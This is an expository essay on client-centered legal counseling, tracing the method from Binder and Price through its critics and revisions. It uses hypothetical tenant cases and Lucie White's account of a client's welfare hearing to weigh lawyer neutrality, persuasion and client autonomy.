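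At a later meeting, the lawyer sets out the legal options. The tenant can go to trial and argue that the lack of heat excuses some or all of the rent. She can settle; the landlord has offered to cancel the debt if she leaves within two months. Or she can do nothing, in which case the court will probably order her out. The lawyer asks whether she sees any other options. She says her brother might lend her the back rent, if the landlord would take it and let her stay.

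They then discuss the good and bad consequences of each option. The lawyer must predict the legal ones, and he thinks she has about an even chance at trial. If she loses, she will have to leave within weeks and will still owe the rent. Binder and Price also want them to discuss economic, social and psychological consequences, which the tenant knows most about. A trial would cost her two days' pay, and she dreads testifying. If she moves, nobody will be there to cook for her mother. The lawyer helps her weigh all this, and she decides.

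At some point the tenant may well ask her lawyer what he would do. Binder and Price wanted him to "parry" the question by explaining why the decision should be hers. They thought that clients were very quick to guess what their lawyer preferred and go along with it. This neutrality about what the client should choose was the most controversial part of their method. They allowed a lawyer to answer if he knew that the client made up her own mind, but a legal aid lawyer who has just met the tenant is unlikely to know that.

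### The argument that clients should decide

Binder and Price's main argument for leaving the decision to the client, which Dinerstein quotes, can be set out in four steps:

1. The best option is the one likely to give the client the most satisfaction.
2. Nobody can identify that option without knowing how much each consequence matters to the client.
3. Lawyers, by and large, cannot know this.
4. Lawyers therefore usually can't tell which option is best, and should leave the decision to the client.

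The right advice depends heavily on the client's values. Suppose the tenant rates staying in her home at 100, leaving in two months without the debt at 40, and losing at trial at 0. With an even chance of winning, a trial is worth 50 to her on average, so she should turn down the settlement. A neighbor with the same case and the same odds, but no mother downstairs, might rate the settlement at 70, so he should take it. A lawyer who gave them both the same advice would be wrong about one of them, even if he had judged their chances in court correctly.

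But the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The lawyer doesn't know how much the tenant wants to be near her mother, but the tenant doesn't know her chances at trial. She could tell him her priorities and let him work out the answer, so Binder and Price need to assume that lawyers can explain the odds to clients more easily than clients can explain their values to lawyers. That is often true, since the tenant may not discover how much she minds leaving until she has to choose. The assumption is less plausible when the legal risks are complicated and the client has one overriding aim.

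Clients can also be wrong about what will satisfy them. The tenant may dread testifying and then find that it takes only ten minutes. A lawyer who has watched a hundred tenants testify might predict her reaction better than she can. He should tell her how those tenants reacted, but his experience gives him little reason to decide for her, because he still doesn't know how she feels about her mother.

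The argument also gives clients less protection than a right to decide would. It leaves the decision to the client because she is more likely to decide correctly, so a lawyer who had known her for twenty years might be entitled to decide for her. Anyone who treats autonomy as a side constraint would object to that. Binder and Price added only that the ABA's Model Code supported client decision-making and that clients more readily accept decisions they have made themselves. Dinerstein found it striking that they offered so few of the many available reasons.

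Even if the tenant should make the decision, her lawyer's opinion might help her, so the lawyer's neutrality needs a separate defense. Binder and Price's case for withholding advice depends on their claim that clients tend to follow their lawyers' preferences. A frightened tenant seems more likely to do this than an executive who hires and fires lawyers. Stephen Ellmann objected in 1987 that withholding advice could itself be manipulative.

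### The exceptions

Binder and Price did not think that the client should always decide. They saw possible exceptions when a client is truly incapable of deciding, when he strongly believes that the lawyer should decide, and when his choice would do him substantial harm "in return for very little gain."

Binder and Price's exception for harmful choices is hard to reconcile with their main argument. To judge that a client would gain very little, the lawyer must know how much the gain matters to the client, and Binder and Price thought that lawyers usually can't know this. Suppose the landlord offers to fix the heat and let the tenant stay, and she refuses because he won't apologize. Her lawyer may think she is giving up her home for nothing, but she may care a great deal about the apology. The lawyer can ask her about it and make sure she understands the risk, but if he overrides her, he is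 relying on his own view of what an apology is worth.

The exception for clients who want the lawyer to decide creates a different problem in legal aid. Some clients sincerely prefer to leave a decision to an expert, while others defer because officials have always made decisions for them. Dinerstein thinks respect for autonomy requires letting clients opt out. He also reports a safeguard proposed by the law professor Mark Spiegel. Clients could hand over particular decisions as each came up, but they could not give up their say at the start of a case, when they know too little to judge what they are giving up.

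### Dinerstein's revision

Dinerstein supported the method but thought the lawyer still had too much control over the list of options. Under Binder and Price's procedure, the lawyer lists options first, usually suing, settling or doing nothing. Clients tend to care about what they will end up with, not which procedure gets them there. By the time the lawyer asks for their ideas, they may assume the important options are already on the list.

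Dinerstein noticed this while teaching a simulated case. A businessman called Fisher has paid for an option to buy 20 acres next to his small shopping center within five years. He must make a payment every November 1 to keep the option. His bookkeeper sends one payment late, and the owner, whose land has risen greatly in value, declares that the option has lapsed. Dinerstein looked at the counseling plans of 30 students who had played Fisher's lawyer over four years. Twenty-five had organized the discussion around suing, settling or doing nothing. Only one began by really exploring business arrangements, such as buying a smaller piece of the land.

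In Dinerstein's version, lawyer and client come up with the alternatives together, starting with the client's goals. They list everything the client might want without asking whether it is realistic. Then they list the legal routes and make a grid with the goals across the top and the routes down the side. For each box, they ask whether that route could achieve that goal. A court might restore Fisher's option, for example, but it could not write him a new contract at a higher price. Negotiation could produce the new contract, but the owner would be very unlikely to restore the old one just because Fisher's lawyer asked. Lawyer and client weigh the consequences only after completing the grid.

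The tenant's case might also look different if her lawyer started this way. When he asks what she wants before mentioning trials or settlements, she may say that she needs to be warm and near her mother, and that she doesn't much care which apartment she has. There is an empty one on her mother's floor. Their grid could look like this:

| | Stay in her apartment, with heat | Move to the empty apartment | Leave without the debt |
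|---|---|---|---|
| Go to trial | Possible, at about even odds | No, the court can't give her a new lease | Unlikely, since she would leave only if she lost |
| Negotiate | Possible, if she pays part of the rent | Possible | Yes, the landlord has offered this |
| Do nothing | No | No | No |

She might also have suggested the empty apartment under the original method, when the lawyer asked for her ideas. But he would already have told her that her choices were a trial, a settlement or nothing, and an apartment down the hall doesn't sound like one of those.

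Binder and Price had considered having lawyers first ask clients what they wanted to do, but decided against it. They feared that a client would wonder why he was paying a lawyer who asked him what to do, or would feel that the lawyer was playing games if she then brought up other options. Dinerstein replied that a lawyer who really wants the client's view can explain why she is asking. He added that a client might be just as annoyed by a lawyer who refuses to give an opinion, as Binder and Price recommended. At a 1989 conference, Binder said he now agreed with discussing the client's goals first.

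Dinerstein acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the revision led to better decisions, and he dismissed his own students' favorable comments as too unreliable to count. He also acknowledged that counseling this way would take longer, could overload clients with options, and might add little when the choices were few or highly technical.

### Dinerstein's verdicts on the arguments

Dinerstein also thought that the two strongest arguments for client-centered counseling were autonomy and the changing relationship between professionals and the public. That relationship was changing above all through informed consent in medicine, which requires doctors to explain a treatment's risks and alternatives before a patient agrees to it.

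Some writers on informed consent hold that a professional can respect autonomy and still try to persuade, as long as she does so by giving reasons. Dinerstein took this view seriously because it suggests that a neutral lawyer may be withholding something the client could use. He still preferred a presumption against persuasion because lawyers are so prone to paternalism, but he would let a lawyer offer an unrequested opinion to a client she believed could resist it.

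The political argument for client-centered counseling is that it gives power to people who lack it. Dinerstein found this argument strong for poor clients but irrelevant to powerful ones. He suggested, but did not show, that clients who learn to assert themselves with a lawyer might go on to do so with government offices. William Simon, another law professor, thought the approach could even leave clients with less power.

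Dinerstein was more cautious about the psychological argument, which draws on Carl Rogers's client-centered therapy and his belief that people can solve their own problems. The argument is useful when a lawyer needs to convince clients that they are capable of deciding. But lawyers are not therapists, and Dinerstein had seen students build superficial rapport and get the facts they needed by pretending to feel empathy. Lawyers can use that skill to manipulate clients as well as to help them.

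Dinerstein judged two other arguments "simply unproven": that the profession's ethical rules support the approach, and that it gets clients better results. Legal writers often made the second claim, and nearly all of them relied on Rosenthal, sometimes by citing one another. Dinerstein thought the most anyone could say was that nobody had proved that traditional lawyering gets better results either. He added that clients who decide for themselves get better results almost by definition, if "better" means closer to what they value. That may be so, but it doesn't show whether a tenant who decides for herself is more likely to keep her home.

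Dinerstein thought the case for client-centered counseling was strongest when the client has little power, when lawyer and client come from different backgrounds and barely know each other, and when they have enough time. Legal aid usually meets all of these conditions except time. At the caseloads Pye recorded, the three-stage interview alone could take all the time a lawyer had for a case. Dinerstein nevertheless thought that clients of busy, routine practices had the most to gain. He had seen students use a short version on the courthouse steps, where they could still offer clients some choice.

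### How law schools teach it now

By 2001, Binder no longer insisted that lawyers stay neutral. He said that many clients want to hear what their lawyer thinks, and that the choice to hear it is theirs. He thought the lawyer should first find out what matters to the client and base her advice on that. She might recommend settlement to a client who mainly wants peace of mind, but not to one who wants to face his opponent in court and doesn't care about the money. Binder thereby conceded that lawyers can sometimes learn enough about a client's values to recommend an option, though he warned that this is difficult and that students need repeated practice.

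Recent textbooks treat the method more flexibly. *Lawyers As Counselors* (Binder, Bergman and colleagues, 2019), the successor to the 1977 book, offers strategies that lawyers can adapt to each case. It also covers criminal cases, business deals, organizations, and clients whose cultural background differs from the lawyer's. *Interviewing & Counseling in the Prospective Client Consultation* (Glesner Fines and Organ, 2026) teaches students to recognize three approaches: authoritarian, in which the lawyer directs; client-centered, in which she largely defers; and collaborative, in which lawyer and client share decisions. Glesner Fines and Organ expect lawyers to move among all three, sometimes within a single fifteen- or twenty-minute conversation.

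Glesner Fines and Organ allow a client-centered lawyer to give her opinion, as long as she gives it to help the client decide. They also warn that too much deference can breach the professional rules, which require candid advice even when the client would rather not hear it. So if a tenant asks a lawyer trained this way what she would do, he can expect an answer.

Whether she would meet such a lawyer depends on whether students keep using the method after they start practicing. Binder called this the most important question in clinical education and said he didn't know the answer. He had begun to survey former students from another of his courses, on taking testimony before trial. Most told him they remembered and used what he had taught, but he had not asked them enough to trust their answers.

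## Criticisms of client-centered counseling, 1980 to 2006

Critics had been attacking client-centered counseling for two decades by the time Binder stopped insisting on neutrality, but few had criticized his textbook. In 1990 Dinerstein found little academic criticism of Binder and Price's method, and two of the scholars who had reservations, Donald Gifford and Paul Tremblay, adopted it anyway. Gifford thought it made counseling look too simple and left too little room for ordinary give-and-take.

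The broader idea of centering legal advice on the client's own choice drew more criticism, from opposite sides. Some critics defended the traditional model. Others belonged to Critical Legal Studies, a movement of left-leaning scholars who argued that seemingly neutral law often protects people who already have power.

### Steering without giving an opinion

In 1987, Stephen Ellmann made the most explicit attack on Binder and Price. He argued that a lawyer who hides his opinion, as they recommended, still steers the client by choosing how to frame the options. The method could therefore contribute to the manipulation it was supposed to prevent.

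The law professor Michelle Jacobs reports in *People From The Footnotes* (1997) that Ellmann defines manipulation as trying to guide another person's thoughts or actions in a direction the manipulator wants, by means that undercut the person's ability to make a choice that is truly her own.

Suppose the lawyer for the tenant with the broken heat thinks she should take the landlord's offer and leave, but never tells her so. He describes the trial first, dwelling on the testimony and the lost pay, and finishes with the settlement, under which she would owe nothing. He repeats it back to her when she says she is tired, but only nods and moves on when she mentions her mother. Everything he tells her is accurate, and she may go home believing that she made the decision herself.

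This fits both parts of the definition. He wants her to settle, and she can't allow for a preference she doesn't know he has. If he had told her he would take the offer, she could have asked why, and might have learned that he was thinking about her odds in court and not about her mother.

A lawyer with no preference among the options isn't trying to guide the client, but the order in which he presents them may still influence her. He can reduce this effect by starting with her goals, as Dinerstein proposed, or by going through the options again in a different order. But a lawyer who has listened to a client for an hour usually does have a preference. Jacobs notes that the leading textbooks warn lawyers not to let their own feelings or values color the process, and cites Ellmann and the law professor William Simon as doubting that lawyers can avoid this.

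A lawyer who gives his opinion openly also steers the client, which is a problem for Ellmann's argument. If Binder and Price were right that clients are quick to follow their lawyers, a lawyer who announces his view may influence the tenant more than one who hides it. Dinerstein complained that most critics had not faced the risks of their own proposals, and this is a good example. The lawyer's opinion is useful to a client who treats it as one more piece of information, but it leaves a client who hears it as an instruction no freer than before. Ellmann's argument gives good reason to doubt that a lawyer's silence makes the decision the client's, but it doesn't establish that lawyers should give their opinions.

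### Mrs. Jones and the plea offer

Neutrality can also leave a client alone with a decision she doesn't know how to make. Dinerstein summarizes critics who thought client-centered lawyers were denying guidance to the clients who needed it most. Simon (1991), in *Lawyer Advice and Client Autonomy*, developed this worry through the case of a client he calls Mrs. Jones, who received fairly passive counseling on whether to accept a plea offer.

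The article criticizes a view of the lawyer's job that Simon describes as influential. On this view, a lawyer's most basic function is to enhance the client's autonomy by helping him understand his situation as fully as she can while influencing him as little as possible.

Those two aims can conflict. For example, a home health aide is charged with shoplifting and insists that she paid. The prosecutor offers probation if she pleads guilty. Her lawyer thinks she has a three-in-four chance at trial, and that the judge probably wouldn't jail her even if she lost. He tells her this, adds that she could lose her job over a conviction, and explains that the choice is hers, as it is under the Model Rules. She has been in the courthouse for four hours and doesn't know how much a one-in-four chance of losing should worry her. She asks what he would do. If he declines to answer, she may well plead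 guilty so that she can go home. To understand her situation fully, she would need to know how an experienced lawyer weighs such a risk, and he can't tell her that without influencing her.

Simon argues that the autonomy view and the paternalist view converge once each is refined. The aide's case shows how this might happen. Under the crude autonomy view, her lawyer should recite the facts and accept whatever she decides. But she may be deciding out of exhaustion, or because she thinks probation leaves no record. A lawyer who cares about her autonomy has to check, so he asks what she most wants to protect. If she says her job, he should point out that a guilty plea puts it at risk.

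A crude paternalist would order the client to go to trial for her own good. But what is good for her depends on how much she cares about her job and reputation and how badly she would take a trial, so a more careful paternalist asks her the same question a client-centered lawyer would. He also knows that forcing her into a trial she dreads would itself be bad for her. His conversation with her is therefore almost the same as the client-centered lawyer's.

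The two lawyers still disagree if the aide understands all of this and wants to plead guilty anyway. The first stops trying to dissuade her, while the second may be convinced that she will regret it and keep pushing. This difference matters most to anyone who treats autonomy as a side constraint. The lawyers also need time to converge, because both have to find out what she cares about. With ten minutes in a courthouse corridor, each is likely to apply the crude version of his view, and which lawyer she has then matters a great deal to her.

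Some clients have no real choice to make. In *Medical Paradigms for Counseling*, Smith looks to medicine for guidance on giving clients bad news, observing that the dominant approach to legal counseling focuses on giving the client choice. A tenant with no defense and no offer from her landlord needs to hear that plainly. If her lawyer goes through a list of alternatives with her, she may go home thinking that one of them could save her apartment.

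### When a lawyer should try to persuade

Dinerstein based his presumption against persuasion on lawyers' tendency toward paternalism. That tendency is also a reason not to let each lawyer decide when to persuade a client, since a lawyer who is too sure of what is good for his clients will also be too sure that a particular client needs persuading.

In a hypothetical group of 100 tenants, each must choose between a trial and a settlement, and all would follow their lawyer's recommendation. Without one, 60 would choose the option that suits them better. If the lawyer knows their chances in court but not what they care about, his recommendations might suit only 50, leaving ten more tenants with the wrong option. If he first learns what matters to each tenant, his recommendations might suit 80, so 20 more tenants would get the better option than if he made no recommendation. Whether he should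 make one therefore depends on how much he has learned about them. A paternalistic lawyer is likely to overestimate this, which supports Dinerstein's presumption.

His exception for clients who can resist the lawyer's opinion is harder to defend. It lets a lawyer volunteer an opinion to a businessman, who can usually disagree with it, but not to the frightened aide, who can't, although she needs help more. It would make more sense to base the exception on how well the lawyer knows the client. He might offer an opinion once he can describe her aims in terms she accepts. Binder's position in 2001 comes close to this.

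Other critics wanted lawyer and client to argue more. They saw counseling as an often contentious dialogue, and believed a lawyer who always defers to the client deprives her of a chance to test her reasons. Their argument is plausible for a client who argues back, but a tenant who has waited weeks for her appointment and can't get another lawyer may hear a challenge to her reasons as a warning to change her mind.

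### Harm to other people

A lawyer who is neutral about what his client should choose may also say nothing about what the choice will do to others. The philosopher David Luban, whom Dinerstein quotes, described client counseling as a kind of negotiation in which the lawyer tries to divert clients from projects that harm the common good. Luban thought that, more often than not, this means inventing another way to give the client what he wants. But his methods also included persuading clients that a plan will hurt them "even when that is not necessarily so," threatening to withdraw and, in extreme cases, threatening to blow the whistle.

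In *Client Counseling and Moral Responsibility*, Cochran, Rhode and colleagues discuss directive, client-centered and collaborative ways for lawyers to handle moral issues. Luban's harsher tactics are clearly directive, and they are easiest to accept when the client is powerful, such as a company that plans to pollute a river.

Deception and threats by a lawyer look much worse in legal aid. Suppose a landlord offers to fix a tenant's heat if she drops out of a complaint she has made with her neighbors. Her lawyer can tell her how dropping out would affect them, and she may want to know. But if he falsely warns her that the deal will backfire, or threatens to drop her case, he is dominating her, even if he is right about what she owes her neighbors, because he is using her lack of other lawyers to impose his view on her.

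### Feelings in place of politics

Client-centered counseling borrows from therapy, and William Simon objected in 1980 that attention to feelings could displace politics. If the tenant complains that her landlord treats everyone in the building like dirt, a lawyer trained in active listening might reply that she sounds humiliated. She feels understood and talks about how embarrassed she is to owe money. The lawyer has shown real interest in her, but the conversation has shifted from how the landlord runs the building to how she feels. Bellow would have wanted the lawyer to ask whether other tenants were cold too.

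Good rapport can also hide bad legal work. Dinerstein cites a 1981 study by Feldman and Wilson, which found that clients would rate lawyers with strong relational skills and low legal competence above lawyers with weak relational skills and high legal competence. If legal aid clients react the same way, a tenant could be more grateful to a warm lawyer who misses a defense than to a brusque one who finds it. Client satisfaction would then be poor evidence that client-centered counseling works.

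Client-centered counseling doesn't prevent the lawyer from asking about the client's neighbors, and a client who feels understood may be more willing to talk about them. But the method starts with one client's problem and ends with that client's decision, so the lawyer has to bring the neighbors in deliberately. Dinerstein thought the critics' arguments limited the psychological case for client-centeredness but didn't justify rejecting it completely.

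A lawyer who accepts Simon's objection runs the opposite risk of putting the cause ahead of the client's wishes. He gives the tenant another option if he asks whether she wants to act with her neighbors. But if he refuses to help unless she joins a suit on behalf of the whole building, he is doing what Derrick Bell later regretted doing in Leake County.

### The interchangeable client

Jacobs thought the textbooks on client-centered counseling had left out the client. She examined the two that dominated clinical teaching in the 1990s, the successor to Binder and Price's book and one by Robert Bastress and Joseph Harbaugh. She thought both taught useful communication skills, but neither dealt in any significant way with the effects of race and class, or to a lesser extent gender, on lawyers and clients.

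Jacobs's favorite example is a foreclosure case in the first book, in which the client is called Mr. Santiago. He is the book's first hypothetical client with a Latino name, and it gives no other information about him. Jacobs asks whether "John Smith" would have done just as well. In Bastress and Harbaugh's book she found four passages that seemed to mention race or gender specifically. Two involve a white person, one involves a Black plaintiff in a housing discrimination case, and one involves a woman with a sexual harassment problem. A student might conclude that a client's race matters only when the client is suing over race. Neither book covers how the lawyer's race or gender might affect the conversation.

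Jacobs argues that this omission harms clients of color. She reexamines a case that another clinical teacher had written about and contends that race-neutral client-centered counseling disadvantaged a Black client. She also cites research by social scientists who worked as counselors, which found that race significantly affected how counselors and clients dealt with each other. The counselor's race and behavior could matter as much as the client's. Neither the case nor the research measures what happens in law offices in general, but race probably affects how lawyers and clients deal with each other too.

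Her second complaint bears on neutrality. She thinks the textbooks assume that clients arrive defeated and easy to manipulate. In her view, lawyers and teachers reached this assumption from a position of privilege, without looking at real clients. They had also decided among themselves how to empower poor people, with little input from poor communities, which had made their own plans. She cites Bell's article on the school cases as evidence.

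If Jacobs is right, Binder and Price's reason for withholding advice fits some poor clients badly. A client may say little because she distrusts the lawyer, not because she is ready to obey him. If she tests him by asking what he really thinks and he turns the question back to her, she has another reason to distrust him. He may then label her "difficult," and Jacobs particularly criticizes how the textbooks treat "difficult" clients.

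Jacobs proposed keeping client-centered counseling and combining its skills with what she called Cross-Cultural Lawyer and Student Self-Awareness Training. The training would have lawyers and students examine their own part in these difficulties.

### Counseling across cultures

Mental health counselors and social workers had been writing about culture and technique for decades before lawyers gave the subject serious attention. In *Interviewing and Counseling Across Cultures*, Tremblay (2002) recalls that a student article on cross-cultural legal counseling went largely unnoticed in 1985, while Jacobs's article was widely noticed. Tremblay set out to find what lawyers should do differently.

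Tremblay points out that textbook interviewing methods rest on assumptions about how people behave: that sustained eye contact shows interest, that open questions let clients speak freely, and that a chronological account gives the clearest version of events. These assumptions would be very reliable if everyone in a lawyer's community communicated the same way. Where people don't, a lawyer who holds a client's gaze to show concern may strike her as rude, and a client who starts her story with the people involved may seem evasive to a lawyer who wants dates.

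Lawyers who try to remedy this by learning about their clients' cultures may end up stereotyping them. Tremblay thinks that a lawyer who ignores likely cultural differences invites malpractice, and that one who presumes to know them from a client's race or background dehumanizes the client. He proposes what he calls heuristics, which let a lawyer tentatively assume that a client shares the habits and values of her cultural group, as long as he is ready to find that she doesn't. The lawyer must also watch for his own cultural preconceptions, which Tremblay calls biases.

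For example, a lawyer may have read that people from his client's background often make important decisions with their families. He could ask whether she would like to bring anyone to the next meeting, but he shouldn't telephone her brother. If he is wrong, she says no and they carry on. This works because the assumption is easy to test and the client corrects it herself. It works less well if the lawyer is too rushed to ask, or if she would find the assumption awkward to correct, such as an assumption that she defers to her husband.

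A lawyer's neutrality may depend on the cultural assumption that an adult should make up her own mind without hearing an expert's opinion. A client who expects an expert to speak plainly might take her lawyer's refusal to give an opinion as a sign that her case is hopeless.

Tremblay argues that a counseling model can work across cultures, because people from different backgrounds share many ways of communicating and client-centered models already encourage tolerance for difference. This is a fair answer to anyone who would discard the textbooks, but it only partly answers Jacobs. A Black client may share all of her white lawyer's manners and customs and still have good reason to distrust him, and knowing more about her culture won't help him much with that distrust.

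### Different values under one name

*Fortress in the Sand* (Kruse, 2006) describes how criticism and revision had produced a variety of approaches that shared the basic ideas of client-centered representation but were in tension with neutrality. To explain the tension, Kruse used theories of autonomy, including the idea of positive freedom, which is a person's actual ability to run her life by her own aims, as opposed to negative freedom, the absence of interference. A lawyer might increase a client's positive freedom by intervening in her decision.

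Kruse distinguished five approaches: holistic representation, narrative integrity, client empowerment, partisan advocacy and client-directed lawyering. Taken at face value, these would lead the tenant's lawyer to act differently depending on which he followed. For example, he might discover a serious mistake in the landlord's eviction notice that gives the tenant a very good chance of winning, but she wants to sign the settlement anyway because she is worn out.

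A client-directed lawyer would explain the mistake, make sure she understood what she was giving up, and help her sign. A partisan advocate would press her to fight, or at least let him use the mistake to get better terms. A holistic lawyer would want to know why she was worn out, and whether help with the rent or her mother's care would change her mind.

A lawyer who cared most about empowerment might suggest that the tenant do the negotiating while he sits beside her, even if he could get more money from the landlord on his own. A lawyer concerned with narrative integrity would pay attention to her account of what happened. She withheld the rent because the landlord wouldn't fix the heat, and if she wins because the notice was faulty, no judge will hear about that. He might therefore offer to argue the heat as well, though it is the weaker defense.

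Each of these lawyers could claim to put the client at the center, but only the first clearly accepts the decision the tenant has announced. Kruse offered the five approaches to help lawyers decide when and how forcefully to intervene in a client's decision. They may well make a conscientious lawyer think harder about why he wants to intervene. But the lawyer also chooses which approach to apply, so one who has already decided that the tenant should fight can find a client-centered reason to keep pressing her.

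## From client stories to rebellious lawyering, 1970 to 1992

### Wexler's rule

In most versions of client-centered counseling, the client makes the decision but the lawyer still does the work. Stephen Wexler had asked more of both lawyer and client in his 1970 article, "Practicing Law for Poor People." His rule was that lawyers should leave to clients whatever clients could do themselves or learn to do.

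Suppose the tenant with the broken heat goes to a lawyer who follows this rule. He explains what to ask the housing inspector for, sits with her while she makes the call herself, and shows her how to keep a dated record of the temperature in her apartment. If her neighbors are cold too, he teaches them all together, and they may not need him next winter. He still goes to court himself if the landlord's attorney files a motion that the tenants couldn't answer.

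Some founders of the federal legal services program had wanted something similar. Jean and Edgar Cahn, the lawyers who persuaded the head of the antipoverty program to set money aside for legal services, did not think professionals could end poverty by fighting it on other people's behalf, according to *A Short History of Poverty Lawyers in the United States*. They wanted poor people to learn to lead their own communities, and worried that lawyers were bringing lawsuits without involving their clients. Edward Sparer, a former labor organizer who directed the legal unit of a New York antipoverty project, put more faith in lawyers and thought they should use the legal process to change the system. The program's guidelines reflected both views. Local offices had to put community members on their boards, and officials encouraged the offices to represent organizations of poor people.

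Wexler's rule takes more time at first. If a lawyer can fill in a benefits form in twenty minutes but needs an hour to teach a client how, teaching saves time only if the client has at least four forms to fill in. But if he teaches ten people in that hour, he spends six minutes on each. The rule therefore works best for problems that recur or that many people share, and less well for an eviction trial, where a tenant could lose her home through a beginner's mistake.

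The rule is also difficult to apply. Most people could learn to argue a motion given enough time, so the lawyer has to judge how much this client can learn before the deadline. A lawyer who underestimates his clients will go on doing everything for them.

Scholars still argue about the essay. Hutchinson (2020), in *Practising law for rich and poor people*, calls it iconic and thinks nobody can make serious headway on the subject without it. He also thinks the essay's assumptions need a fresh look because poverty lawyers' work has changed since 1970.

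### Mrs. G. and the welfare department

A client who has learned to speak for herself also needs to be able to speak freely. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing before officials cut or stopped their benefits. In *Subordination, Rhetorical Survival Skills, and Sunday Shoes* (1990), the legal scholar Lucie White described a welfare hearing she had handled as a legal aid lawyer in a small North Carolina town.

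Her client, whom she calls Mrs. G., was a 35-year-old Black woman raising five daughters on food stamps and a little over $300 a month in welfare. One Friday morning she came to White's office without an appointment. She had a letter from the county welfare department claiming that it had overpaid her and telling her to meet its fraud investigator on Monday. Mrs. G. did not read well, but she understood that "overpayment" meant fraud, and a grand jury had recently indicted several local women for welfare fraud.

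White's waiting room was full. She told Mrs. G. that she didn't have to go to the meeting or sign anything, canceled the meeting by telephone, and asked her to come back on Tuesday. Mrs. G. went on Monday anyway, because she was afraid not to. She signed a statement that she owed the county about $600 and agreed to let it take $30 a month out of her benefits. When White heard this, she suddenly saw a woman trapped between two bullies, both telling her what to do. Then she lost her temper and asked Mrs. G. why she hadn't listened.

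After they had calmed down, Mrs. G. explained where the money had come from. She and her oldest daughter had been slightly hurt in a car accident, and they had $592 left from the insurance after medical bills and a lawyer's fee. Before cashing the check, Mrs. G. took it to her caseworker and asked whether she could keep the money. The caseworker consulted a supervisor and told her she could spend it as she liked. Mrs. G. took her daughters shopping for food, school dresses, shoes, and the sanitary pads they always ran out of at the end of the month. She also made two payments on furniture.

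Two months later, a supervisor found the caseworker's note about the check in a random review. Under a new rule on lump-sum payments, the county should have stopped the family's benefits for almost two months, on the assumption that they could live on the insurance money. Nobody had been required to warn recipients about the rule. The county wanted its money back and faced a fine if it did not try to collect.

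White thought they might need a hearing. She told Mrs. G. that the choice was hers and that she could withdraw at any time, as a client-centered lawyer would. But White could see that Mrs. G. felt pushed, and when Mrs. G. uneasily agreed, White did not question the decision. Ellmann had described this kind of steering, but in this case the lawyer noticed it and wrote it down.

### The two stories

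White could think of two stories to tell at the hearing. In the first, the county had no right to the money because its own caseworker had told Mrs. G. that she could spend it. Lawyers call this argument estoppel. In the second, Mrs. G. had spent the money on necessities to avoid a crisis, and the rules made an exception for that.

With the first story, Mrs. G. could accuse the department of wronging her, but the county and the state would unite against her, and White expected the hearing officer to side with them. The second story was more likely to succeed, because state officials disliked the lump-sum rule and had privately told a colleague of White's that they would interpret the exception generously. But Mrs. G. would have to account for everything she had bought, and would appear as a struggling mother begging for mercy.

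White explained both stories, though she wondered why she was doing so, since lawyers usually treat the choice between stories as tactical and make it alone. Mrs. G. didn't see why officials needed to know what she had bought, and she asked White what to do. White replied that she wanted the department to admit its mistake but was afraid of losing. Mrs. G. asked why they couldn't tell both stories. White, who had been agonizing over which to choose, agreed at once.

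They rehearsed for the hearing, including the hostile questions White expected about the girls' fathers and why Mrs. G. didn't have a job. Mrs. G. said her daughters' old shoes were so worn that other children at school made fun of them. White asked her to bring the old shoes as evidence.

### What Mrs. G. said

The hearing took place in a small room at the welfare office. Mrs. G. brought her two oldest daughters and five shoe boxes. The county official who ran the welfare program was already chatting with the hearing officer. Mrs. G.'s caseworker, a Black woman about her own age, came in and sat beside him.

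White first asked Mrs. G. whether she had shown the caseworker the check before cashing it. Mrs. G. stammered that she might have, but she wasn't sure, and the caseworker was always busy. She and White had discussed her conversation with the caseworker many times. White tried to refresh her memory, saw that she was growing more uncomfortable, and gave up on the first story.

They moved on to the necessities. Mrs. G. described the mattresses, the table, the frozen meat and the sanitary pads, while the others shifted in their chairs. White then asked why she had needed to buy new shoes. Mrs. G. looked at her for a moment and said she had bought her daughters Sunday shoes. They already had shoes for school, but she wanted them to have nice ones for church. She spoke only two or three sentences, in a stronger and calmer voice than White had heard from her before.

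White did not ask to see the old shoes or argue that the new ones were a necessity. She felt that legal language could add nothing to what Mrs. G. had said. Afterward Mrs. G. was cheerful and asked how she had done, and White told her she had been wonderful.

They lost. White asked the chief hearing officer to review the ruling, and three days later the county's welfare director called to say the county was dropping its claim. He said the county had looked carefully at the records and decided it would not be fair to make Mrs. G. repay the money. When White told Mrs. G. the news, she said she had only wanted to do the right thing.

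### White's explanations

The hearing was formally fair, since Mrs. G. could testify, present evidence and have a lawyer beside her. White argues that Mrs. G.'s race, sex and poverty nevertheless limited what she could safely say. If she had repeated the caseworker's advice, she might have exposed bad management in the office that paid her benefits, or given it another Black woman to blame. More generally, White argues that people with little power often learn to speak cautiously or indirectly to survive. Officials then treat this way of speaking as a defect, so a right to be heard helps such people less than it helps confident speakers.

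White wanted an explanation that treated Mrs. G. as more than a victim. Perhaps she had obeyed both the investigator and the lawyer to protect herself from each without committing to either. At the hearing, she may have kept quiet about the caseworker to protect her, or because she refused to display her poverty in front of a Black woman who had won respect within the system. White connected the shoes with the importance of the church in Black communities since slavery. On this reading, Mrs. G. was insisting that she, not the welfare department, should define what her family needed.

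White also criticizes herself for assuming that "strategy" meant choosing among legal arguments, her own area of expertise. As a result, Mrs. G. said little while they planned. Yet Mrs. G. had spent her life working out what the town's white officials wanted and how to deal with them, while White was an outsider there. White suspects that she cast Mrs. G. as a victim partly because a helpless client would need a lawyer's protection.

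White offers all these explanations as possibilities, and she does not report asking Mrs. G. why she spoke as she did. A simpler explanation for what Mrs. G. said about the shoes is that she had just sworn before God to tell the truth, and they may really have been for church. That wouldn't explain her silence about the caseworker, but the two could have had different causes.

Mrs. G. had a legal right to speak, had rehearsed her testimony and had a committed lawyer beside her, but she still did not repeat in the hearing room what she had said in the lawyer's office. White, her lawyer, believed in letting clients choose, yet misjudged what Mrs. G. wanted to say. We have some reason to trust White's account, because it reflects poorly on her. One case can show that such things happen, but not how often. This case also doesn't show that speaking in her own way helped Mrs. G. keep the money.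 She lost the hearing where she spoke that way, and the county gave way only after White appealed, possibly because fighting an appeal over $592 was not worth the effort.

### Alfieri and the lawyer's version of the client

In another 1990 work, White called for lawyers to "continually cede to 'clients' the power to speak for themselves" (quoted in Mansfield, *Deconstructing Reconstructive Poverty Law*, 1995). Anthony Alfieri made the harshest case against lawyers who speak in the client's place. His "Reconstructive Poverty Law Practice" (1991) draws on his own representation of a client he calls Mrs. Celeste.

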